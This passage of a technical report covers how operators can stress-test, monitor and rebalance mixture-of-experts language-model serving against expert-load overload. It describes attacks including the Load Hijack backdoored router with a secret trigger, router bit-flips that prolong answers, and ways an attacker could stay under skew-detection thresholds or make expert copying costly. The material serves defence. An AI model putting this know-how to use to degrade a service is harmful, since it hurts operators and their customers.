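The slowdowns in the previous sections came from particular models, GPUs and settings, so they are only a rough guide to any other service. An operator can measure slowdowns more accurately by stress-testing an isolated copy of its own service, where a failure harms no customers. Serving software has settings that create uneven expert load or a memory shortage, so the test doesn't need attack prompts.

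### Making two runs comparable

A stress test compares runs that should differ in only one respect. The test copy of the service therefore needs the same weights, GPU type, expert-parallel size and software version as the real one, with the same experts on each GPU. If a load balancer moves experts between runs, the operator may measure the effect of the new placement instead of the overload.

Even identical runs can give different results. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues, 2026) measured three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in vLLM on an A100 GPU. With its least controlled method, median TTFT varied by an average of 15.2% between repetitions. This variation is enough to obscure the 22% slowdown that Huang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight GPUs.

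Their final protocol reduced the variation to 2.2%. They started a fresh server for each prompt length, discarded the first 30 seconds of every run, waited ten seconds between runs and repeated each run five times. They added these controls in cumulative stages, so the results don't show which one helped most. The 2.2% figure is for medians, and P99 usually varies more.

In this protocol, one server handles 40 runs before it restarts, so cached prefixes can carry over from one run to the next. Olympio and colleagues didn't record cache hits. In Addagada's measurements, a cached prefix cut TTFT by a factor of 4.6, a bigger difference than any TTFT slowdown Huang and colleagues measured on eight GPUs. The cache should therefore start every run in the same state, either empty or filled by the same earlier requests. An empty cache is simpler, but it makes ordinary requests slower than they are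 in the real service, so an attack looks milder by comparison. *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* (Chandrasekar and Kramberger, 2026) recommends reporting the cache hit rate with every result.

The warm-up should include both ordinary and overloaded traffic. vLLM can compile GPU programs the first time a calculation with a new shape needs them, and an overloaded expert may produce a shape that ordinary traffic never did. The compilation time could then be mistaken for a slowdown caused by the overload. According to vLLM's *Environment Variables*, operators can have the server compile these programs for every possible shape at startup, which adds a couple of minutes to the startup time.

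Ordinary and abnormal prompts also need to have the same number of tokens, because longer prompts take longer to prefill. If the abnormal prompts were 10% longer, their length alone could explain nearly half of a 22% slowdown. Matching word counts isn't enough, since unusual text often splits into more tokens. When Zhang and colleagues tested their secret trigger, they added a neutral prefix of the same length to the ordinary prompts.

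Answer length and sampling settings should match too. Chandrasekar and Kramberger processed the same 1,000 requests at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Throughput was 6,767 tokens per second at temperature 0 and 5,573 at 0.7.

### Sending realistic traffic

In many load tests, each simulated user waits for an answer before sending the next request. If 100 such users each get an answer after one second, the server receives 100 requests per second. If an overload makes each answer take five seconds, the users send only 20 requests per second and the queue stops growing. Real customers don't wait for each other's answers, so the queue would keep growing. Chandrasekar and Kramberger criticise tests with a fixed number of users for this reason. Olympio's team used such a test, so an operator might copy the team's controls but not its traffic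 pattern. A better test replays arrival times from the service's own logs, including bursts, whether or not earlier requests have finished.

The load generator can itself cause delays. Chandrasekar and Kramberger tested several generators against a simulator that returns tokens without running a model, so nearly all the measured delay came from the generator. With a target of 1,000 requests per second, vLLM's benchmark tool reached 146 and Inference X reached 443. These single-process tools added between 8 milliseconds and 58 seconds to the measured latency. Inference Perf, the researchers' own tool, spreads the work over many processes. It reached the full rate and added 0.63 milliseconds. Its developers ran this comparison themselves, but an operator can easily repeat the check by running a load generator against a simulator at the planned rate.

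A test of one copy of a model usually needs far fewer than 146 requests per second, so the tools that come with the serving engines are often good enough. vLLM's tool lets the operator set the request rate and number of prompts, and it reports TTFT percentiles. SGLang's tool can send random text or real conversations from ShareGPT. Random text is a poor choice for an MoE model because the content of a prompt determines which experts the model uses.

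The operator should test at the load of the service's busiest hour as well as at a typical load. In the tests by Olympio and colleagues, median TTFT was 91 milliseconds with 200 simultaneous users and about 12 seconds with 500. An attack that takes away a tenth of a server's capacity might have no noticeable effect at 200 users but do a lot of damage near the point where queues begin to form.

### Creating the overload through settings

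vLLM's *Token-to-Expert Routing Simulator* replaces the router's choices with artificial ones. It has two built-in patterns. The uniform pattern picks experts evenly at random, and the normal pattern favours experts with numbers near the middle of the range.

The normal pattern is too mild to imitate an attack and is closer to ordinary traffic. If eight GPUs hold the experts in numerical order, its formula sends 19.5% of the assignments to each of the two middle GPUs, an imbalance of 1.56. Using more GPUs can't raise this above about 1.6. Fu and colleagues measured imbalances of 1.47 to 1.76 in ordinary traffic on eight GPUs.

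Operators can add their own patterns. Repetitive prompts should produce an imbalance of about 2.5 for Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight GPUs, as calculated earlier. A custom pattern reaches this if it sends 21.4% of assignments to one GPU's experts and spreads the rest evenly:

8 × (0.214 + 0.786 ÷ 8) = 2.5

The simulator applies a pattern without identifying which request each token belongs to. The operator therefore can't skew only some of the requests, but they can calculate the overall imbalance for each share of abnormal traffic. If ordinary tokens have an imbalance of 1.6, abnormal tokens have an imbalance of 2.5, and both overload the same GPU, the overall imbalance is 1.69 when 10% of tokens are abnormal and 2.05 when half are.

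Simulated routing makes the model produce nonsense, so its answers may not end normally and speculative decoding would probably fail. The operator therefore has to set a fixed answer length and turn off speculative decoding.

NVIDIA's *Performance Analysis* describes a "perfect router" mode in TensorRT-LLM that runs the real router to keep the timing realistic, then discards its output and spreads the tokens evenly. Comparing throughput with and without this mode shows how much uneven routing already slows serving under ordinary traffic. NVIDIA treats an improvement of more than 10% as a sign of significant imbalance. The mode currently supports only the gpt-oss models, and it is suitable only for testing because it produces wrong answers.

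The operator can simulate a memory shortage by setting a smaller KV cache. On the 48 GB example GPU, reducing the cache from 27 GB to 5.4 GB leaves ordinary customers as much space as they would have if long requests held 80% of it. This reproduces the queueing and preemption, but not all of the slower decoding, because the GPU doesn't have to read the long requests' caches at every step. A second test with harmless long documents and fixed answer lengths would include that slowdown.

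### Measuring ordinary customers

The operator should label the ordinary requests and calculate their latency separately. If 10% of requests are abnormal and very slow, the P99 of all traffic is the latency of an abnormal request, even if ordinary customers notice nothing.

Extra traffic slows a server whatever it contains, so the test needs two points of comparison:

| Run | Traffic |
| --- | --- |
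| Baseline | Ordinary requests |
| Load control | The same requests, plus extra ordinary ones |
| Stress test | The same requests, plus equally many abnormal ones of the same length |

The difference between the last two runs is the damage done by the abnormal content. In a memory test, the requests are abnormal because of their length, so the load control should instead process the same total number of tokens in shorter requests. Repeating the runs with abnormal requests making up, say, 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 50% of the traffic shows the share at which the service starts to miss its SLO.

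A P99 estimate needs many requests. A run of 1,000 leaves only ten above the 99th percentile, and chance alone could easily make the number above the true P99 anything from 4 to 16. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) uses the same formula as opinion polls:

requests needed = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

where p is the percentile as a fraction and z is 2.576 for 99% confidence. For P99 with a margin of 0.05 percentage points, this gives 262,742 requests, which take more than seven hours at ten per second. A margin of 0.5 points needs only about 2,600 requests, but the reported P99 could then be anything between the true 98.5th and 99.5th percentiles.

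An operator who only wants to know whether an attack breaks the SLO can count late requests. Suppose the share of late requests doubles from 1% to 2%. With 10,000 requests in each run, the count rises from about 100 to 200, far more than chance would explain. With 1,000 requests, it rises from about 10 to 20, which could be chance.

These calculations treat requests as independent, but a long queue delays many neighbouring requests at once. Several separate runs are therefore more informative than one long run with the same number of requests. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for computers in cars, requires 99.9th-percentile latency for most tests but only the 90th percentile for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no safety-critical role there. The 90th percentile is quicker to estimate, but it can miss an attack that slows only a few requests.

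Researchers disagree about whether to combine the measurements into one number. Chandrasekar and Kramberger favour dividing each request's total time by the number of output tokens, so that queueing, prefill and decode all count. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) warns that such normalisation can hide long scheduling delays. That warning matters more for a stress test, so the operator should keep TTFT and TPOT separate here too.

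### Weights that overload a GPU on command

A stress test can't find an overload that only a secret trigger sets off. Load Hijack, a tampered-router attack that Zhang and colleagues described in August 2026, uses such a trigger. The attacker publishes the altered model for others to download, and the model spreads ordinary text across the GPUs as usual until a prompt starts with the trigger.

RepetitionCurse needs repetitive text, but a filter for repetitive prompts would probably miss Load Hijack, because all the text after its trigger can be normal.

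Zhang and colleagues tested the routing on three models and four collections of text. In every combination, between 92.3% and 95.6% of the triggered assignments went to the chosen experts. With ordinary text, the share stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the unaltered model's. They measured the delay only for Mixtral, where P99 TTFT was 1.43 times normal and throughput was 0.86 times normal, as reported earlier. For traffic with σ = 0.74, if every request's TTFT rose by a factor of 1.43, the share of late requests would rise from 1% to 3.3%, according to the log-normal formula in the section on latency targets.

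The attack relies on a known, fixed placement of the experts, so moving them would weaken it. If an operator shuffled Mixtral's experts across four GPUs, the two chosen experts would share a GPU in only about one layer in seven.

The attack measurably changes the model's perplexity, which is a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text (lower is better). The table compares the perplexity of the unaltered and altered models when no trigger is present.

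| Model | Web text, unaltered | Web text, altered | Wikipedia text, unaltered | Wikipedia text, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.10 | 12.20 | 7.95 | 9.72 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 12.74 | 15.22 | 13.79 | 14.98 |
| OLMoE | 18.92 | 19.42 | 19.20 | 19.88 |

Mixtral's perplexity on web text rose by 34%, which a routine check should catch. OLMoE's rose by less than 4% on both kinds of text, which an operator could attribute to harmless fine-tuning. Accuracy tests are even less reliable. Mixtral lost only 0.4 percentage points on each of two standard tests, although Qwen1.5-MoE lost almost 4.

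A perplexity check also needs a trustworthy copy of the same model for comparison. If someone has re-uploaded a well-known model, the operator can compare its weights directly with those of the original release to find any change. This comparison doesn't help if the original publisher is the attacker, or if the model is a fine-tuned version whose weights should differ from the original.

Comparing files can't detect changes made after the model is loaded into memory. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* that a few experts in each model are especially active when the model ends an answer. Flipping three bits of router weights per expert made the router avoid those experts, so answers often continued to the length limit. In principle, an attacker who shares a GPU with the service could flip these bits by disturbing the GPU's memory.

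Lin and colleagues changed the bits in software and didn't demonstrate the attack on physical hardware. The altered models were also easier to detect than the paper suggests. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy on a film-review classification test fell from 92% to 2% or less, and regular quality checks could catch such a drop. Running the model on GPUs not shared with outside tenants would remove the access this attacker needs.

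### Detecting uneven load during service

Tampered weights and hostile prompts both show up in the number of tokens each GPU receives. The rank-skew score is the busiest GPU's load divided by the average load, the same imbalance ratio defined in the section on expert routing, but measured on live traffic.

vLLM has a component that captures the experts chosen for each token in each layer. An operator can combine these records with the expert placement to calculate the score.

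For groups of 24 prompts on four GPUs, Zhang and colleagues divided the busiest GPU's share of assignments by an even share and raised an alert when the ratio exceeded 1.3. An even share is 25%, so an alert meant that one GPU had received more than 32.5% of the assignments (1.3 × 25%).

| Triggered share of traffic | Rank skew | Alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.04 | No |
| 10% | 1.21 | No |
| 30% | 1.80 | Yes |
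| 100% | 3.78 | Yes |

The detector missed the 10% case because ordinary traffic diluted the overload. The target GPU received 94.5% of the triggered assignments but only 23.4% of the ordinary ones. With 10% triggered traffic, its total share was

0.1 × 94.5% + 0.9 × 23.4% = 30.5%

That is a skew of 1.22, close to the measured value. By the same calculation, an attacker would stay below the threshold until about 13% of the traffic was triggered. The detector caught traffic that was 20% triggered.

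Failing to detect the smaller attack may not matter much on this system. Throughput fell by 14% when all traffic was triggered, so a 10% share would reduce it by about 1.4% if the loss is proportional. The stress test can provide a more useful threshold than 1.3 because it shows the skew at which customers start getting late answers.

On many services, a threshold of 1.3 would also raise constant false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues measured 2.4 to 2.8 for gpt-oss-20b without any attacker, and NVIDIA's *Scaling Expert Parallelism in TensorRT LLM (Part 2)* reports that imbalance is common at large EP sizes. Operators therefore need to record the normal range for their own model, placement and traffic. With a reading every ten seconds, even a threshold that only 1% of normal readings exceed would produce about 86 false alarms a day.

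For some models, the score may barely separate an attack from normal traffic. Repetitive prompts should give gpt-oss-20b an average imbalance of about 3 on eight GPUs, only slightly above the 2.8 that ordinary mathematics questions reached in the model's most uneven layers.

The operator should also calculate the score for each layer before averaging, because totals across layers can hide an overload that moves from GPU to GPU. Load Hijack is easier to see in the totals because it overloads the same GPU in every layer it attacks. A skew toward the same GPU in most layers, but only for certain prompts, is therefore a reason to suspect the weights.

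Skew alone doesn't show that customers are suffering. vLLM's *Expert Load Balance (EPLB)*, a guide for servers with Ascend processors, advises operators to track it alongside P99 TTFT, average TPOT and processor utilisation. Similar pairs of measurements can help identify the other problems in this report:

| What changes | Likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| TTFT and rank skew rise | Uneven expert load |
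| TTFT and preemptions rise while free cache memory falls | Long requests filling GPU memory |
| TTFT rises and the prefix-cache hit rate falls | Lost prefixes |
| TPOT rises and the server accepts fewer drafted tokens | Failed speculation |

None of these patterns proves that someone is attacking the service. A new customer who uploads thousands of similar forms could cause the first pattern by accident. Comparing each customer's measurements would show whose requests are responsible, but the operator still has to judge whether the use is legitimate.

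If the evidence points to tampered weights, the operator should take the model out of service and replace it with a trusted copy. Zhang and colleagues tested a repair for cases where no trusted copy is available. They retrained only Mixtral's router on ordinary text with a balancing penalty, without knowing the trigger. The share of triggered assignments that went to the attacker's chosen experts fell from 94.5% to 24.3%, almost the same as in the unaltered model. The repair took 2.8 hours, compared with 8.5 hours for the original tampering.

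The repaired model's perplexity on ordinary web text was 11.15, better than the tampered model's 12.20 but still well above the original model's 9.10. Zhang and colleagues tested the repair on one model and didn't try it against an attacker who had prepared for it.

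## Rebalancing expert load while the service runs

If monitoring shows that one GPU regularly has far more expert work than the others, the operator can redistribute that work. Some methods take effect only when the service restarts, while others act within a single batch. The faster methods can follow a changing load, but they add more overhead, which an attacker might try to exploit.

### Using smaller expert-parallel groups

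Huang and colleagues advise providers to limit the expert-parallelism (EP) size until serving software balances load better. In their tests with fully hostile batches, time to first token for Qwen3-30B-A3B rose 2.15-fold on 32 GPUs, 1.76-fold on 16 and 1.22-fold on 8. For Mixtral, it rose 2.48-fold on 8 GPUs and 1.23-fold on 2.

Smaller groups help with ordinary traffic too, because each GPU holds more experts and their loads partly even out. *EasyBalance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that when Qwen3-30B-A3B ran without any attack, 8–10% of expert-computing capacity went unused on two GPUs and 35–38% on eight. The eight-GPU figure corresponds to an imbalance of about 1.5 to 1.6.

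The main drawback of dividing the model among fewer GPUs is that each needs more memory for weights. If DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take one byte each and divide evenly, each of 32 GPUs holds about 21 GB of weights, and each of eight holds about 84 GB. On a GPU with 141 GB of memory, the space for everything else falls from 120 GB to 57 GB, so long requests can fill the KV cache sooner. Throughput also falls because each GPU runs more experts with fewer tokens for each, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the same amount of arithmetic takes longer when it is split between more experts.

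Smaller groups also protect less than the slowdowns above suggest. As calculated earlier, one hostile batch does about as much damage in a group of 8 as in a group of 32, because the larger group has more ordinary tokens to dilute it. Smaller groups help most if an attacker can fill many batches at once.

### Keeping overload-prone experts apart

Repetitive prompts tend to use the same few experts in a model's middle layers, so an operator can put those experts on different GPUs. For each expert, Huang and colleagues counted the repetitive prompts that sent it over 90% of their tokens. Their greedy algorithm takes the experts in descending order of this count and puts each one on the GPU with the lowest total count among those that still have room.

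Suppose four experts have counts of 50, 40, 6 and 4, and two GPUs have room for two experts each. Placing them in numerical order puts the two experts with the highest counts on the same GPU, for totals of 90 and 10. The greedy algorithm separates them, for totals of 54 and 46.

In a simulation of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 16 GPUs, this reduced the bottleneck score by 36.7%, about as much as any placement could. The model uses six of its 64 experts for each token. If the experts are placed at random, the busiest GPU holds 1.59 of a prompt's six experts on average. A perfect placement leaves at most one on any GPU, which is 37% less.

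Placement alone can't divide one expert's tokens between GPUs. If every token uses the same k experts and there are M GPUs, then

lowest possible imbalance = M ÷ k, or 1 if M is smaller than k

This is why the algorithm didn't help Llama 4 Scout, which uses one expert per token and so always has an imbalance of 4 on four GPUs. The formula also shows why placement helps less in large groups of GPUs. Even a perfect placement leaves Qwen3-30B-A3B with an imbalance of 4 on 32 GPUs.

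These results are simulated scores, and Huang and colleagues didn't measure latency with the new placement. They also built the placement from the same kind of prompts they tested it on. The algorithm doesn't account for ordinary traffic, so it could put two experts that customers use heavily on the same GPU. An operator should check the balance under both attack and ordinary traffic before adopting the placement.

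### Copying busy experts every few minutes

DeepSeek's Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB) adapts expert placement to recent traffic. It counts the tokens each expert has received, gives the busiest experts extra copies, and rearranges the experts so that each GPU should get a similar load. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (Huang, Lou and Xiao, 2026) reports that DeepSeek spread the 256 experts of DeepSeek-V3 over 320 GPUs for decode, leaving 64 GPUs for extra copies.

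EPLB helps with ordinary traffic, but how much depends on the task. Wu and colleagues found that, on eight GPUs, it reduced unused capacity from 37% to 23% on one task and from 35% to 29% on another. Those gains came from rearranging the experts, and adding one extra copy per GPU reduced unused capacity by only one more percentage point. In a training workload with 32 GPUs and 640 experts, *TopoEP* (2026) reports an imbalance of 8.39 without balancing and 2.88 with EPLB, even though each GPU had room for four extra copies.

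The bottleneck scores reported earlier came from placements that EPLB computed from ordinary traffic alone. Huang and colleagues then mixed in hostile prompts and had EPLB compute a new placement. The table compares the scores before and after this new placement with those of the greedy algorithm. The last column gives the score for the lowest possible imbalance.

| Model | EP size | EPLB before hostile traffic | EPLB after hostile traffic | Greedy placement | Lowest possible |
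| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Learning from hostile traffic helped EPLB only a little. A likely reason is that EPLB balances the total load over many prompts, whereas stopping this attack requires separating the experts that a single prompt uses together. On eight GPUs, the greedy placement would cut the imbalance for Qwen3-30B-A3B from 2.4 to about 1.3, which is lower than the imbalance Wu and colleagues measured for ordinary text without balancing.

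The test probably understates how much extra copies could help. If Llama 4 Scout's overloaded expert had a second copy and the server divided its tokens evenly between the two, the imbalance would fall from 4 to 2. The score didn't change, so the simulation probably didn't divide tokens this way.

A bigger problem is that the placement changes slowly. *A Per-Step Load-Balancing Engine for Expert-Parallel MoE Serving* (Li, Wang and So, 2026) reports that DeepSeek updates the extra expert copies every ten minutes during prefill. A short attack can therefore end before the placement changes, and the next placement may then suit the attack better than the customers' traffic, because it is based on counts that include the attacker's requests. An operator could use a skew alert to trigger an update early, and exclude suspicious requests from the counts.

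### Dividing tokens between copies at every step

When an expert has several copies, the server also has to choose which one processes each token. Li, Wang and So report that vLLM chooses by the token's position and SGLang at random, both without checking which GPUs are busy.

This can make EPLB worse than no balancing. Li, Wang and So used recorded decode traffic from Qwen3-30B-A3B on 64 GPUs and found an imbalance of about 4.2 with the default placement and 4.8 with EPLB. EPLB had put copies of a layer's two busiest experts on the same GPU, which works only if the server sends some of their tokens to other GPUs. Their version of EPLB always copied a GPU's busiest expert to a fixed neighbour, so other versions may not have this problem.

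At every decode step, their own system, Relief, recalculates for every layer how to divide the experts' work among their copies. An exact solver takes about 100 microseconds, which can be longer than the layer takes to run. Relief's approximation takes 28 microseconds or less and gets within 0.5% of the best possible balance. Reusing a division for just one more step lost 62–92% of its benefit, so recalculating less often doesn't work well. Relief moves no weights, so an attacker can't increase its overhead by shifting the load. But it can divide only the work of experts that have copies. On 64 GPUs, even the best division left an imbalance of about 3.4.

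All these figures count tokens, which may be the wrong measure for decode. Fu and colleagues found that decode speed depends mainly on how many different experts a GPU has to read. *Efficient MoE Serving in the Memory-Bound Regime* (2025) therefore chooses copies to minimise the number of experts that the busiest GPU has to run. Splitting an expert's tokens between two GPUs can work against this, because both then have to read its weights.

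### Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism

Nguyen and colleagues go further and move experts during the batch that needs them. Their method, Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism (LLEP), works like this in each MoE layer:

1. The GPUs add up how many tokens the router has sent to each expert. If the busiest expert has less than 1.3 times the average, they use standard expert parallelism.
2. Otherwise, LLEP sets a limit for each GPU. In the main tests, this was the average load per GPU.
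3. Starting with the busiest expert, it keeps as many tokens as possible on the GPU that normally holds that expert.
4. It assigns the excess to the least-loaded GPUs, but avoids moving fewer than 1,024 tokens at a time because small pieces run inefficiently.
5. The GPU that holds the expert sends its weights to the GPUs that will help, and these process the excess tokens.
6. The outputs return to the GPUs that sent the tokens, as usual.

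Suppose four GPUs have 24,000, 6,000, 5,000 and 5,000 tokens to process, and 22,000 of the first GPU's tokens are for one expert. The average is 10,000. LLEP leaves 8,000 of the expert's tokens where they are and sends 4,000, 5,000 and 5,000 to the other GPUs, along with a copy of the expert for each. Every GPU then has 10,000 tokens, so the imbalance falls from 2.4 to 1.

Each token still goes through the experts that the router chose, so the method doesn't change what the model calculates. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on eight H200 GPUs with artificial skew, and separately ran two complete models on mathematics data:

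| Routing | What they timed | Speed compared with standard expert parallelism | Peak memory per GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | One layer | About the same | About the same |
| Natural, gpt-oss-120b | Whole model | Up to 1.9 times | Not reported |
| Natural, gpt-oss-20b | Whole model | Up to 2.2 times | Not reported |
| Artificial, up to 95% to one expert | One layer | Up to 6.1 times | Down to about a fifth |

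The benefit grew steadily with the skew. For gpt-oss-20b, the paper's introduction gives a speedup of 1.4 times, but the results section and the conference poster by Nguyen and colleagues give 2.2 times.

The largest speedup requires more skew than a customer is likely to cause. If 95% of expert assignments go to one GPU and the rest spread evenly, the imbalance is about 7.7. Repetitive prompts should produce an imbalance of only about 3.2 for gpt-oss-120b on eight GPUs. The whole-model speedups are also much larger than the 19% that Fu and colleagues got from better balance on eight GPUs. Nguyen and colleagues measured against their own implementation of standard expert parallelism, so an operator who already runs vLLM or SGLang should probably expect a smaller speedup.

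LLEP kept peak memory nearly constant at every level of skew. This result may matter more for availability, since an overloaded GPU can run out of memory and crash.

### Whether an attacker can make the copying expensive

LLEP sends weights only when the load is uneven, so an attacker could try to trigger transfers in every layer. Measurements from *ISER-MoE*, an NVIDIA system that also copies busy experts during each layer, give a rough idea of how long these transfers would take. One expert of DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up 37 MB, and copying four takes 330 to 898 microseconds on GB200 GPUs. By comparison, each unit of imbalance adds 1,051 microseconds to a layer in the timing formula quoted earlier.

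Lowering the imbalance from 2.5 to 1 therefore saves about 1,580 microseconds, which is more than the copying takes even if it can't overlap with other work. Lowering it from 1.3 to 1 saves only 315 microseconds. Copying four experts at that point could take longer than it saves, and an attacker could exploit this by keeping the load slightly uneven. With these figures, copying starts to save time overall at an imbalance between 1.3 and 1.9. The operator should set the threshold from measurements on their own hardware.

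The GPU that holds a busy expert can also become a bottleneck, because it must send a copy to every helper. When NVIDIA's researchers replayed ordinary traffic, the busiest sender sent seven to ten copies per layer at the 99th percentile. *ISER-MoE* has the network switch duplicate the data, so each expert leaves its GPU only once. It also limits each GPU to sending four experts per layer, which caps the extra work hostile traffic can cause.

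In the replay, *ISER-MoE* removed 98–99% of the excess load. Measured prefill throughput rose by 17.4% on school mathematics and 7.2% on prompts from AI agents. But in a complete service with separate decode GPUs, output rose by only 1.4–1.9%. Operators should therefore judge a balancer by its effect on TTFT and throughput, because removing nearly all the imbalance may change them very little.

### Predicting the next layer's load

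Copying would delay the layer less if the weights arrived before the tokens. *Libra* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, ICLR 2026) predicts which experts the next layer will use. A token's hidden state changes slowly from one layer to the next, so Libra runs the next layer's router early, on the current hidden states. While the current layer is still computing, Libra copies the experts it predicts will be busy.

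Libra then processes the tokens whose experts are already on the same GPU while the CPU works out how to divide the remaining tokens between copies. Libra's predictions were 73–92% accurate on two large models, compared with 11–47% for Lina, an older system that uses a table of past routing. A wrong prediction puts a copy in the wrong place but doesn't change the answer, because the real router still chooses the experts.

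On eight H200 GPUs, Libra raised prefill throughput by up to 19.2% compared with existing methods. It also kept the imbalance close to 1 when the type of text changed during the test. Of these per-batch tests, this one comes closest to simulating an attacker who shifts the load, but it used only ordinary text. Libra caps how many extra experts each GPU receives, so shifting the load can increase the copying only up to a point. Text that made the predictor fail would be a more promising attack, but nobody seems to have looked for any.

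Libra's design may also be hard to extend to large groups of GPUs. It sends every token to every GPU so that communication can start before it has computed where the tokens will go. This adds little overhead on eight closely connected GPUs, but the extra traffic grows with the size of the group.

### Combining work from different layers

EasyBalance (Wu et al., ICML 2026) splits a large batch into several micro-batches and lets them progress through the model at different speeds, without moving any experts. The GPUs can then process one layer for some tokens together with another layer for others.

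An earlier example had GPU A with 10 milliseconds of work in one layer and 2 in the next, and GPU B with 2 and then 10. Run one after the other, the layers take 20 milliseconds. If the two loads come from different micro-batches, EasyBalance can run them together, and both GPUs finish after 12. For any two loads w₁ and w₂,

max(w₁ + w₂) ≤ max(w₁) + max(w₂)

where max is the load on the busiest GPU. So combining the loads never increases the time that expert work takes in this model, and it saves time unless both loads are heaviest on the same GPU.

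With ordinary text on eight GPUs, EasyBalance reduced unused capacity from at least 35% to about 20% in most tests. The effect on total time was smaller. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on one task, splitting the batch cut the time from 10.15 to 8.60 seconds, and EasyBalance cut it by a further 4.5%, to 8.21 seconds.

Wu and colleagues didn't test EasyBalance on hostile traffic, but it should help against repetitive prompts, which tend to overload different GPUs in different layers. It would do little against Zhang and colleagues' tampered router, which overloads the same GPU in every attacked layer. Shifting the load adds almost no overhead, because the scheduler takes less than 0.3 milliseconds per step with four micro-batches. However, the time needed for its most thorough search grows exponentially with the number of micro-batches, so larger deployments would need one of the simpler versions.

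### Dropping the excess

A capacity limit reacts just as fast and needs no copies, but it changes the model's answers. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) gives the share of expert assignments lost as

share dropped = sum of max(0, N_i − c × N̄) ÷ sum of N_i

where N_i is the number of tokens sent to expert i, N̄ is the average per expert and c is the capacity factor. On ordinary test data, dropping 12% of the overloaded tokens made Mixtral 85% faster.

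Hostile traffic changes that trade-off. Suppose 30% of the tokens in a batch use the same two of Mixtral's eight experts, the rest are spread evenly, and c is 1.5. The formula gives an overall loss of 10%, but all of it falls on the two overloaded experts, which lose 21% of their tokens. Unless the server can tell customers apart, ordinary tokens routed to those experts skip them at the same rate as hostile ones.

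The table compares the remedies. Only the greedy placement and EPLB have faced hostile prompts, and only in simulation.

| Method | Tested on | Outputs exact? | Cost if an attacker shifts the load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy placement | Simulated attack | Yes | None, because nothing moves during service |
| EPLB | Natural skew, simulated attack | Yes | Limited by the update interval, but the next placement may be worse |
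| LLEP | Natural and synthetic skew | Yes | Repeated weight transfers |
| Libra | Natural skew, including changing text | Yes | Copying is limited, but predictions could fail |
| EasyBalance | Natural skew | Yes | Very little |
| Capacity limit | Natural skew | No | More dropped tokens |

### What an algorithm can guarantee

Tests can't cover every way that load might shift, so some researchers have looked for guarantees that hold for any sequence. In July 2026, Huang, Lou and Xiao modelled a service in which each expert has at least one GPU and s spare GPUs can hold extra copies. At each step, the algorithm sees the load on every expert, assigns the spare GPUs and pays

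cost = largest (load ÷ number of GPUs) of any expert + number of GPU assignments removed and added

Suppose there are two experts and one spare GPU, and the loads alternate between (6, 2) and (2, 6). If the spare GPU always moves to the busier expert, each step has a latency of 3 plus a penalty of 2 for the move, a total of 5. If it stays with one expert, the latency alternates between 3 and 6, an average of 4.5, so following the load is worse than ignoring it. With peaks of 10 instead of 6, the total is 7 per step for following the load and an average of 7.5 for staying, so moving becomes worthwhile.

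Huang, Lou and Xiao compared their algorithm with the best sequence of assignments chosen with full knowledge of future loads. They proved that the algorithm's expected cost is at most a constant times √(log s) times the cost of that sequence, plus a fixed amount. The constants in the proof give a factor of about 10 for 64 spare GPUs. They also showed that no algorithm can avoid the √(log s) factor in the dual, a related problem that their proof relies on, but this left open whether the original problem allowed a better result.

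In August, D'Ambrosio (2026) presented an algorithm in *A Deterministic Constant-Competitive Algorithm for Dynamic Mixture-of-Experts Serving* and proved that its competitive factor doesn't grow with the number of experts or GPUs. The algorithm makes no random choices, so its guarantee holds even against an attacker who watches the service and adapts. The July guarantee doesn't cover such an attacker, because it is an average over random choices for loads fixed in advance.

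The newer algorithm isn't necessarily better in practice. Its factor is ten times a constant that nobody has calculated, so the July bound may well be smaller for a realistic number of GPUs. The July algorithm also runs in polynomial time, while D'Ambrosio makes no claim about the newer one's running time.

The July proof also limits how much an attacker can gain by forcing the balancer to move GPUs. Its algorithm first plans with fractions of a GPU and then rounds them to whole ones. In every step, the expected cost of moving GPUs is at most twice the latency cost of that plan. An attacker who alternates the load can therefore cause some wasted moves, but their expected cost can't far exceed that of the delay they respond to. Neither model includes network congestion, and both measure success against the best assignment in hindsight. If hostile traffic is so heavy that even this assignment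 misses the latency target, customers will still face delays although the guarantee holds.

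## Limiting what one customer can consume

Rebalancing helps the GPUs get through more work, but one customer can still take most of their capacity. To prevent that, an operator needs to limit each customer by the resources their requests use. Requests per minute and tokens per minute are easy to count but are poor measures of resource use.

### What a token count leaves out

Suppose two customers each send a request that totals 8,500 tokens to Llama-3.1-8B on the 48 GB example GPU, at 35 milliseconds per output token. One submits a long document and gets a short answer, while the other asks a short question and gets a long answer. *Mell* (2025), a system for managing KV caches across GPUs, models each request's cache as growing linearly until the request finishes. Its average size is then the prompt plus half the answer, so

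memory use = 128 KiB × (prompt tokens + answer tokens ÷ 2) × answer tokens × TPOT

| | Long document | Long answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt and answer tokens | 8,000 and 500 | 500 and 8,000 |
| Average cache | 1.08 GB | 0.59 GB |
| Time held | 17.5 s | 280 s |
| Memory use | 19 GB-seconds | 165 GB-seconds |
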